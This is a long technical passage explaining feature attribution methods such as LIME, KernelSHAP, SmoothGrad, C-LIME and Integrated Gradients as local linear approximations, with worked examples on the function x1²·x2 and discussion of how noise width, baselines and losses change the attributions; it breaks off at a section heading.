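# Feature attribution as local linear approximation: neighborhoods, losses and the no-free-lunch theorem

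## What it means to explain a prediction with a local linear model

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A model takes a list of values, called features, and returns an output. For instance, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and record of bankruptcy and return the probability that the applicant will repay. A feature attribution for that applicant assigns each feature a number meant to show how much it mattered to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The patient's sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative weight. A doctor can check these weights against medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

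Many models need explaining because they are black boxes. Their users can run them on any input and see the output but cannot follow the computation in between, either because the owner keeps it secret or because a neural network has too many parameters for anyone to trace. Researchers have proposed many attribution methods to explain such models, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) draws on 56 papers that introduced one. Some methods take derivatives of the model, others erase parts of the input and measure the change in the output, and one uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight of the most popular methods all amount to fitting a linear model to the black box around the input and using that linear model's weights as the attribution.

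### A function small enough to check by hand

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \cdot x_2$ can stand in for a black box. At the input (2, 3) it outputs 12, and the task is to explain how $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ each contributed to that output.

A linear model would be easier to explain. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant: $g(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$. The weights describe the model almost completely, so they make an attractive explanation. But the products of weight and value are also a natural choice, and the two can rank features differently. For $4x_1 + 3x_2$ at the same input (2, 3), the weights are (4, 3). They give the change in output per unit of each feature, and they rank $x_1$ first. The products are (8, 9). They give each feature's share of the output of 17, and they rank $x_2$ first. People who debug linear models regularly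 inspect the products, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

A curved function such as $f$ has no fixed weights, but at each point it has a slope along each feature. The gradient, $\nabla f$, is the list of those slopes. At (2, 3) it is (12, 4), so raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 with $x_2$ fixed raises the output by about 0.12, twelve times the step. For a deep network, Sundararajan and colleagues regard the gradient as the natural analog of a linear model's coefficients. The analogy holds only near the point where the gradient is computed, because the slopes change from point to point. At (1, 1), for example, the gradient of $f$ is (2, 1).

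A slope measures how the output would respond to a change in a feature. To measure how much the feature contributed, we also need to define its absence. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so absence is usually represented by a baseline, a set of reference values such as a black image for a picture classifier or a vector of zeros for a text model. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where $f$ is 0. The choice of baseline affects the attribution. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attribution is (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes along the second line.

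All eight methods rest on perturbations, changed copies of the input on which one runs the model again. There are several ways to make them:

- Adding the random noise (0.1, −0.2) to (2, 3) gives (2.1, 2.8), where $f$ is about 12.35.
- Shrinking both features by half gives (1, 1.5), where $f$ is 1.5.
- A mask, a vector of zeros and ones, keeps a feature's value where it has a one and substitutes the baseline where it has a zero. The mask (1, 0) gives (2, 0), where $f$ is 0.

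For images, Ribeiro and colleagues let each entry of the mask control a super-pixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, because a list of weights for single pixels would mean little to a reader.

A linear model fitted to outputs close to 12 will differ from one fitted to outputs that are mostly 0. For this prediction, KernelSHAP, the method derived from game theory, returns (6, 6), and Gradient × Input, one of the derivative-based methods, returns (24, 12). Both are correctly computed. The KernelSHAP values add up to the output and give the two features equal credit, while the Gradient × Input values add up to 36 and give $x_1$ twice as much credit as $x_2$.

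### The definition and its four open choices

Han and colleagues call the common recipe local function approximation, or LFA. Let $f$ be the black-box model, $x_0$ the input to explain, and $\mathcal{G}$ a class of simple models, any one of which could serve as the explanation. Random noise $\xi$, from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, combines with $x_0$ through some operation $\oplus$ to make a perturbation $x_\xi = x_0 \oplus \xi$. A loss $\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$ measures how far apart the black box $f$ and a candidate $g$ are at that perturbation. The explanation is

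$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over draws of the noise, and $\arg\min$ denotes the member of $\mathcal{G}$ that makes this average smallest. This member, $g^*$, is the surrogate. When it is linear, its weights are the feature attribution. In practice, one draws a few thousand perturbations, runs $f$ on each, and fits the simple model whose outputs are closest to those of $f$ on average. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this took under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 perturbations of an input to a model of 1,000 decision trees.

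The formula leaves four choices open, and settling them defines a method. The surrogate class $\mathcal{G}$ could contain small decision trees or rule lists, but all eight methods use linear models, so this choice does not distinguish them.

The noise distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which perturbations the explanation takes into account and how much weight each one gets. It is usually called the neighborhood of $x_0$, but its perturbations don't have to be close to $x_0$. For example, the neighborhood can include a mask that removes all but one feature.

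The operation $\oplus$ is usually addition or multiplication. Addition moves each feature up or down from its current value. Multiplication shrinks features or sets them to zero, and a feature that is already zero stays at zero whatever the noise.

The remaining choice is the loss. Squared-error loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, $(f(x_\xi) - g(x_\xi))^2$. Gradient-matching loss is the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and $g$, $\lVert \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(x_\xi) \rVert^2$. Han and colleagues accept a loss only if its average is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every perturbation in the neighborhood. Gradient-matching loss meets this condition except that its average is also zero when $f$ and $g$ differ by a constant.

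The definition selects the surrogate with the lowest error in its class, even if that error is high. Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that if the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

### Eight methods as eight settings

The table gives the settings for each method. The baseline is always zero, so multiplying a feature by zero switches it off. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature.

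| Method | Perturbation | Noise ξ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x_0 + \xi$ | Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, drawn for each feature | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x_0 + \xi$ | the same Gaussian | gradient matching |
| Gradients | $x_0 + \xi$ | the same Gaussian as $\sigma$ shrinks to 0 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x_0$ | one number, uniform between 0 and 1, shared by all features | gradient matching |
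| Gradient × Input | $\xi x_0$ | one shared number, uniform between $a$ and 1, as $a$ rises to 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | $x_0 \odot \xi$ | masks, with more weight on those that leave the input closer to $x_0$ (exponential kernel) | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x_0 \odot \xi$ | masks, with most weight on those that keep nearly all features or nearly none (Shapley kernel) | squared error |
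| Occlusion | $x_0 \odot (1 - \xi)$ | masks with a single 1, which marks the one feature to remove | squared error, on the drop in output |

The loss in the last column determines what access to the model a method needs. Squared error needs only the model's outputs, so anyone who can query a model can run C-LIME, LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion on it. Gradient matching needs derivatives, which a bank's customer or an outside auditor will rarely have. Models built from decision trees have no useful derivatives at all.

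C-LIME and SmoothGrad differ only in their loss, and LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the masks. KernelSHAP and Gradient × Input differ in both neighborhood and loss, and on the running example they give (6, 6) and (24, 12). KernelSHAP fits the model's outputs over masks that remove features entirely, while Gradient × Input fits its slopes in a very small region near (2, 3).

### From LIME to the eight-method account

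The idea of explaining a prediction with a local fit comes from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explanation to be "locally faithful", and defined it as the simple model that minimizes a locally weighted error plus a penalty for complexity. A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed treating any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, use a surrogate of the same form, a linear function of a mask. They also found how to weight the masks so that LIME's regression returns Shapley values, a method called KernelSHAP. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players might join.

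Their result concerned masks and did not cover most derivative-based methods. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) covered both kinds in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, showing that gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all minimize the same error measure, which they named infidelity, under different perturbations. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) then proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, their variant of LIME for continuous features, give the same explanation in expectation if both use the same Gaussian noise.

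Han and colleagues extended the list to eight methods and proved that no single fit works for every neighborhood. They describe earlier work as connecting only two methods, only perturbation methods or only gradient methods. This overlooks the work of Yeh and colleagues, which covers both families and which they do not cite. Han and colleagues' framework is still more general in one respect, because it lets the user choose the loss as well as the perturbations. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that another advantage is that a result proved once for the framework holds for every method within it.

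LIME fits the framework awkwardly. Han and colleagues require $f$ and $g$ to take the same kind of input, but LIME pairs a model of continuous features with a surrogate that takes masks. They remark that LIME is therefore not true function approximation, though they still include it in their table.

### Holding two attributions that conflict

Feature attribution methods often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms in the United States. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting toward the denial and another showed it counting against. The interviewees cared about which features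 ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

The same researchers showed students, researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting attributions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know what to do. Attributions still conflict in the 2026 credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features over the whole dataset, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranks eleventh under SHAP.

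Han and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the different neighborhoods and losses, listed in the table, that the methods use to approximate the model. Some of the earlier measurements fit this explanation well. On a dataset of criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. In the table, the first pair uses additive noise and the second uses multiplicative noise.

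But the grouping may also arise because Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the feature's value, while the other two methods do not. The linear model $4x_1 + 3x_2$ has the gradient (4, 3) everywhere, so the choice of neighborhood cannot change it. Yet multiplying that gradient by the feature values at the input (2, 3) gives (8, 9), which reverses the ranking of the features. Someone with two conflicting attributions should therefore first check whether both are in the same units, either output per unit of feature or output.

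Random sampling may also cause explanations to disagree. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on it, so a second run on the same input changes the numbers, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. The table also leaves out correlation between features, which *GRANITE* (2026) names as one of two main sources of disagreement, along with how methods treat interactions between features. Every mask in the table fills in zeros regardless of the remaining features' values, but an applicant with no income and a large mortgage may be unlike anyone the bank has seen.

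If the attributions still conflict after these checks, the framework lets the user choose between them according to the question they want to answer. Suppose a loan officer has one attribution from KernelSHAP and one from SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP summarizes how the score changes when baseline values replace whole entries in the application, while SmoothGrad summarizes how it changes when every entry shifts a little. The officer has a reason to prefer SmoothGrad for telling the applicant whether a slightly higher income would have helped, and KernelSHAP for dividing the score among the entries.

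## Adding random noise to the input: gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all add Gaussian noise to the input, and the noise's standard deviation σ is the width of the neighborhood. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the perturbations of (2, 3) have an $x_1$ between 1 and 3. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at the perturbed inputs, while C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at those inputs. The gradient is the limit of both as σ shrinks to zero.

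### Why anyone would average gradients

SmoothGrad began as a way to clean up heat maps of an image classifier's gradient, which has a slope for every pixel. These maps often have bright specks that seem unrelated to the object in the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed that the specks arise because the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved in small steps from one image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice, and recorded the slopes for a single pixel along the way. The slopes changed a great deal, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

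The function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ behaves similarly. The sine term adds a ripple that never changes the output by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope swing between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise of width 0.05, which is wide enough to cover several ripples, gives 1 to within 0.0001.

It is less clear that the ripple should be removed. Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the specks reflected how the network classifies images, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which still uses SmoothGrad, leaves the question open. Someone who wants to know whether an imperceptible change could alter a prediction needs to take the ripple into account. The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but they had no ground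 truth to compare the maps with.

### SmoothGrad as a fit to the slopes

A linear surrogate $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has the same gradient, $w$, everywhere. For $n$ draws of noise $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the average gradient-matching loss is therefore

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi_i) - w \rVert^2.$$

To find the best $w$, differentiate and set the result to zero:

$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\nabla f(x_0 + \xi_i) - w\big) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_0 + \xi_i).$$

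The loss is convex in $w$, so this point is its minimum, and it is exactly the SmoothGrad formula. The derivation doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution or require many draws, so the minimum and SmoothGrad agree for any fixed set of perturbations, as Han and colleagues point out.

Four noise vectors, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), are enough to check this by hand. The gradient of $x_1^2 x_2$ is $(2x_1x_2,\; x_1^2)$, so at the four perturbed inputs it is (18, 9), (6, 1), (16, 4) and (8, 4). The average is (12, 4.5), and no other $w$ has a lower loss on these four points.

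With unlimited draws of width 1, SmoothGrad gives (12, 5), whereas the gradient at the input is (12, 4). The extra 1 comes from the slope along $x_2$, which is $x_1^2$. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 increases this slope by 5, from 4 to 9, but lowering $x_1$ to 1 reduces it by only 3. Ups and downs of equal size don't cancel, and the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2+\xi_1)^2\big] = 4 + 4\,\mathbb{E}[\xi_1] + \mathbb{E}[\xi_1^2] = 4 + \sigma^2.$$

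The slope along $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$. Here the changes cancel because the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the other, so the average stays at 12.

The extra 1 also appears if we blur the function before taking its gradient. Averaging $f$ over noise of width 1 around each point turns $x_1^2x_2$ into $x_1^2x_2 + x_2$, whose gradient at (2, 3) is (12, 5). In general, SmoothGrad in expectation is the exact gradient of the blurred model. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves this for convex functions and uses it to optimize functions with kinks.

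### C-LIME as a fit to the outputs

C-LIME uses the same noise but compares outputs. Agarwal and colleagues obtained it by simplifying LIME. They removed the complexity penalty and the step in which LIME's software bins continuous features. They also removed the weights on the perturbations, since Gaussian noise already favors small changes to each feature.

It is easiest to write the surrogate as a function of the noise, $b + w \cdot \xi$. C-LIME then minimizes

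$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_0+\xi) - b - w\cdot\xi)^2\big].$$

Differentiating with respect to $b$ gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(x_0+\xi)]$, because the noise averages zero. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi\, f(x_0+\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[\xi\xi^\top]\, w = \sigma^2 w.$$

So $w$ is the covariance between the noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. This is the usual slope of a regression line, computed for each feature. Agarwal and colleagues give the general form. If $a$ is a perturbed input and Σ is any invertible covariance matrix for the noise, then

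$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

No derivative of $f$ appears in this formula. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, connects it to SmoothGrad. For a standard normal variable $Z$ and a suitable function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,h(Z)] = \mathbb{E}[h'(Z)].$$

The left side is large when $h$ tends to rise, so that it is high for positive $Z$ and low for negative $Z$. The right side is the average slope of $h$. The two sides are equal because the bell curve $\varphi(z)$ has the derivative $-z\varphi(z)$, so integration by parts replaces the factor $z$ with a derivative of $h$. For example, if $h(z) = z^3$, the left side is $\mathbb{E}[Z^4] = 3$ and the right side is $3\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = 3$.

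For noise of width σ in several features, the lemma becomes $\mathbb{E}[\xi f(x_0+\xi)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0+\xi)]$. Substituting this into the equation for $w$ gives

$$w = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0+\xi)],$$

which is SmoothGrad in expectation. In the running example with width 1, the covariances of the output with the two features are 12 and 5, so C-LIME also returns (12, 5). C-LIME therefore estimates an average of gradients from outputs alone.

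The lemma equates two averages over the whole Gaussian distribution, so the methods can disagree on a finite set of draws. At the four perturbed inputs above, $f$ is 27, 3, 16 and 8. The regression slopes are (27 − 3)/2 = 12 and (16 − 8)/2 = 4, so C-LIME returns (12, 4), while SmoothGrad returned (12, 4.5). The gradients reflect how $x_1$ affects the slope along $x_2$, but the four outputs do not, because none of the perturbations changes both features at once.

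Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, describe SmoothGrad as a squared-error fit under Gaussian noise. This is right in the limit of many draws, but on a finite sample only the gradient-matching loss reproduces SmoothGrad exactly. Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated data, the finances of Polish companies and online shopping sessions. In all three cases, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations after only about 100 perturbations.

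### Where the equality breaks

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the function have a slope almost everywhere, which is too weak. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) gives the proper condition, which is roughly that the function has no jumps and that adding up its slopes between two points gives the change in its value. This condition allows kinks, so the equality covers networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

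SmoothGrad and C-LIME disagree when the model's output jumps. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes above a threshold and 0 for incomes below it, and an applicant sits exactly at the threshold. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for any noise width σ. C-LIME returns about 0.4/σ, because higher incomes go with higher outputs. The same paper extends Stein's lemma with a term for each jump, equal to the size of the jump times the height of the bell curve there, and this term accounts for the whole difference between the two methods. A decision tree's output changes only at such jumps, so SmoothGrad gives zeros for decision trees, while C-LIME still gives a usable attribution.

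The result also depends on whether the regression includes a constant. Fitting $w \cdot x$ to the raw perturbed inputs without one gives about (8.57, −0.14) for the running example at width 1, because the weights have to fit the overall level of the output as well as its slopes. Centering the inputs on $x_0$, as Han and colleagues do in their derivation, fixes this in expectation. With a finite sample, it is still worth fitting the constant, because the noise never averages exactly zero and the output of 12 multiplies whatever imbalance remains. With 1,000 draws of width 0.01 and no constant, the error in each weight is typically about 38, several times the weights themselves. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) lists equivalent formulas for the smoothed gradient that use only function values, and two of them avoid the problem by using differences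 between outputs.

A penalty on large weights, which LIME normally includes, also breaks the equality. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ changes the solution to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. For λ = 1, this halves the attribution at width 1 to (6, 2.5). At width 0.1, the attribution is only about (0.12, 0.04), because the perturbations barely change the output and the penalty dominates.

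### Shrinking the width to zero

As σ goes to zero, $(12, 4 + \sigma^2)$ goes to (12, 4), the plain gradient. Han and colleagues prove this limit by letting the noise distribution concentrate at $x_0$. They assume that the gradient has compact support, meaning it is zero outside some bounded region. The running example doesn't meet this condition, and neither does any linear model with a nonzero weight. The limit also holds under the weaker assumption that the gradient is continuous at $x_0$ and grows no faster than some power of the distance from it, because the Gaussian's thin tails then suppress distant values.

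The gradient can be discontinuous at a kink. A ReLU has slope 0 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other, so at zero SmoothGrad gives 1/2 at every noise width, and also in the limit as the width shrinks, although the function has no slope there. This is rarely a problem, since an input seldom falls exactly on a kink. In an experiment on a network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues found that the fitted explanations approached the plain gradient as the noise narrowed.

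### Choosing the width

The width can change which feature appears most important, even when the fit is exact:

| Width σ | SmoothGrad and C-LIME | Output of C-LIME's surrogate at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (12, 4.01) | 12.03 |
| 1 | (12, 5) | 15 |
| 2 | (12, 8) | 24 |
| 3 | (12, 13) | 39 |

At width 3, $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$. The surrogate also moves away from the prediction it is supposed to explain. The model outputs 12 at (2, 3), but the best linear fit over the wide neighborhood gives 39 there. Both results are correct for their neighborhoods but are poor guides to small changes around (2, 3).

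A very small noise width makes sense if the model's slopes are steady near the input, or if the question concerns tiny changes. Otherwise the explanation reflects small, rapid fluctuations in the model's output. A large width removes them, but the explanation then depends on the model's behavior at inputs that may be unlike any in its training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the trade-off as accepting slightly less local attributions for clearer maps.

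For images, Smilkov and colleagues found that a width of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, though the best value varied from image to image. The evidence on scaling the width to each input is mixed. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains networks that take graphs as input, used the same width for all inputs because this was more stable in its experiments. It also ignores the signs of the slopes when averaging them, so its version of SmoothGrad is not the gradient-matching fit derived above.

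Choosing the noise width takes more thought for tabular data because the features have different units. A width of 1 might mean one dollar of income and one whole extra loan. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, then used noise of width 1 in their main experiments. That noise is as wide as the variation across the whole dataset, so the neighborhood is hardly local. It is better to set each feature's width separately, based on the change of interest, such as a plausible rise in income. The closed form allows this because Σ can have different variances on its diagonal.

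The distance between a perturbation and the input also depends on the number of features. With $d$ features, it is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For 1,000 features and a width $\sigma$ of 0.1, nearly all perturbations lie about 3.2 from the input, so a width that looks small for each feature can still put most perturbations far away. Tan and colleagues found that the distribution with the best local fit depended on the radius of interest, and they recommend choosing the distribution to suit that radius.

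### How much the width stabilizes the explanation

A wider neighborhood should make explanations change more slowly from one input to the next, because nearby inputs then share most of their perturbations. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient of $f$ never exceeds length $M$, the expected explanation changes with the input at a rate of at most $M/(2\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighborhood.

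The bound has the right form, but its constant is too small. Take $f(x) = |x|$, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, and set the width $\sigma$ to 1. SmoothGrad gives 0 at $x = 0$ and about 0.08 at $x = 0.1$, but the theorem allows a change of only 0.05. The error occurs where the proof measures the difference between two Gaussians by the area between their curves. Agarwal and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality there, but it bounds half of that area. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a bound of $M/\sigma$, the same rate that *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* proves for convex functions.

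A direct calculation gives a slightly tighter bound. For a unit direction $v$, the rate of change of the expected explanation is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0+\xi)\,(v\cdot\xi)]/\sigma^2$. Its length is at most $M\,\mathbb{E}|v\cdot\xi|/\sigma^2$, or about $0.8M/\sigma$. The function $|x|$ attains this bound at zero. Doubling the width $\sigma$ still halves the bound.

But the bound doesn't apply to models with unbounded gradients, such as the running example. Moving from (2, 3) to (2, 4) raises the first attribution from 12 to 16 however wide the noise is, because noise only smooths out ripples narrower than itself.

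Agarwal and colleagues compared each input's explanation with those of ten close neighbors and found that the largest difference fell toward zero as they drew more perturbations. The expected explanations don't depend on the number of draws, so this fall reflects shrinking sampling error and doesn't test the constant. SmoothGrad was steadier than C-LIME for a given number of draws.

### Inputs that cannot take added noise

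Some features, such as whether an applicant has gone bankrupt, have no meaningful values between the ones they take. Adding noise to that entry might change a 0 to 0.3, which describes no possible applicant. A neural network will still return an output and a slope for this input, but its training did not determine what they should be. Han and colleagues consider continuous noise invalid for binary and discrete inputs, and Agarwal and colleagues removed the categorical features from both of their real datasets. One can instead hold such features fixed and add noise only to the others, but the attribution then omits the fixed features.

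Continuous features can also have limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* advises keeping noisy images within the valid range of pixel values. Clipping them to that range makes the noise non-Gaussian, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME can differ even with unlimited draws.

When features are correlated, independent noise can produce unrealistic inputs, such as raising an applicant's total debt while lowering every loan that makes it up. Correlated noise is more realistic, but it changes the attributions. In the running example, noise of width 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the two features gives (13, 5). If one feature is exactly the sum of others, noise that preserves the sum has a covariance matrix with no inverse. C-LIME then has infinitely many best fits, which divide the credit differently between the total and its parts.

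## Shrinking the input toward a baseline: Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scale the input instead of adding noise to it. Multiplying the input (2, 3) by a factor α between 0 and 1 gives a point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Integrated Gradients averages the model's slopes along the whole line, while Gradient × Input takes the slopes only at the input. Both then multiply each slope by the feature's value.

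### Why the neighborhood reaches so far

A model's output can level off while its input keeps increasing. The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, even though the output depends only on $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, add that a local fit such as LIME can fail in the same way, because its perturbations may never leave the flat region.

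Flat regions were common in the image classifier that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They scaled 30 photographs from black up to full brightness and recorded the score of the top class. Every score leveled off, in most cases by the time the photograph reached a fifth of full brightness. In one photograph, the classifier recognized a reflex camera with a score of 0.994, but the pixels with the largest slopes were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the slopes had highlighted pixels that the classification did not need.

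They also deleted the top-ranked tenth of the pixels from 150 images, and the score fell further under the Integrated Gradients ranking than under the gradient ranking. But the comparison favored Integrated Gradients, because the test deletes pixels by setting them to black and Integrated Gradients also measures change relative to a black image.

### Definition and completeness

For an input $x_0$ and a baseline $x'$, the definition is

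$$\mathrm{IG} = (x_0 - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x_0 - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the running example, the gradient at $\alpha(2, 3)$ is $(12\alpha^2, 4\alpha^2)$. The average of $\alpha^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average gradient is (4, 4/3). Multiplying by (2, 3) gives (8, 4).

These add up to 12, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Let $h(\alpha)$ be the model's output a fraction α of the way along the line. Moving along the line changes all the features at once, so

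$$h'(\alpha) = (x_0 - x') \cdot \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x_0 - x')\big).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x_0) - f(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The argument works if $f$ has kinks but not if it has jumps, so completeness fails for decision trees, whose attributions are all zero.

Completeness also provides a check on numerical error, since software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the value completeness requires, and they advise adding points if the error is larger. In the running example, 20 points give a total of 12.92 when placed at the far end of each step and 11.99 when placed at the middle.

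### Integrated Gradients as a fit to the slopes

To write the method as a fit, we give each feature its own factor. With the baseline at zero, the output as a function of the factors is $f(2\xi_1, 3\xi_2) = 12\,\xi_1^2\,\xi_2$, and its slopes in the factors are $(24\,\xi_1\xi_2,\; 12\,\xi_1^2)$. Each is the model's ordinary slope times the feature's value. The surrogate $b + w \cdot \xi$ is also a function of the factors, and its slopes are $w$ everywhere.

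Now draw a single number α, uniformly between 0 and 1, and set every factor equal to it. The gradient-matching loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\, \lVert x_0 \odot \nabla f(\alpha x_0) - w \rVert^2.$$

As with SmoothGrad, the best $w$ is the average of the slopes:

$$w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\nabla f(\alpha x_0)\big].$$

This is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. In the running example, the slopes are $(24\alpha^2, 12\alpha^2)$ and their average is (8, 4). Squared-error loss could not uniquely determine these weights, because on the line the surrogate's output depends only on their sum.

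Han and colleagues set the constant $b$, which the slopes do not determine, to the model's output at zero. Completeness then makes the surrogate match the model at both ends of the line, with 0 at the baseline and 12 at the input. Halfway along, the surrogate gives 6, but the model gives 1.5.

### One factor or one per feature

The published derivation is unclear about how to draw the factors. The table in Han and colleagues' paper makes ξ a single number. In that case there is only one slope to match, the derivative of $12\xi^3$, which is $36\xi^2$. The surrogate's slope is $w_1 + w_2$, so the loss is

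$$\mathbb{E}\big[(36\,\xi^2 - w_1 - w_2)^2\big],$$

and any weights that sum to 12 minimize it. The pairs (8, 4), (6, 6) and (100, −88) all fit equally well. Yeh and colleagues meet the same limit in their own framework: if the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline, minimizing infidelity guarantees completeness and nothing more.

The proof in Han and colleagues' appendix makes ξ a vector, which gives one slope per feature. It says only that the vector is uniform between 0 and 1, which most naturally means that each entry varies independently. The perturbations then fill the box with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). The average of $\xi_1\xi_2$ is 1/4 and the average of $\xi_1^2$ is 1/3, so the fit returns (6, 4), whose entries sum to 10.

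The derivation works if ξ is a vector whose entries all equal the same draw, and the slopes are still taken feature by feature:

| Factors | Slopes matched | Attribution at (2, 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | One, along the line | Any pair that sums to 12 | 12 |
| Independent draw for each feature | One per feature | (6, 4) | 10 |
| Same draw for every feature | One per feature | (8, 4) | 12 |

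Han and colleagues compared their fits with the output of a standard software library on 100 test inputs and found a close match. This doesn't show whether they used the line or the box, since both would give the same answer if the model were linear. The neural network for the life-expectancy data may be close to linear, because its test error was 0.000082 and linear regression's was 0.000098.

Even the repaired version does not fully fit their rule that the average loss must be zero exactly when the model and the surrogate agree on the neighborhood, up to a constant. Their proof assumes that two functions with equal outputs on the neighborhood also have equal slopes there. That is true of smooth functions under Gaussian noise, which spreads in every direction, but not on a line. The functions $3x_1$ and $2x_2$ both equal $6\alpha$ at every point $\alpha(2, 3)$, yet their slopes with respect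 to the factors are (6, 0) and (0, 6). Integrated Gradients therefore depends on how the model behaves just beside the line as well as on it.

### Closing the range on 1

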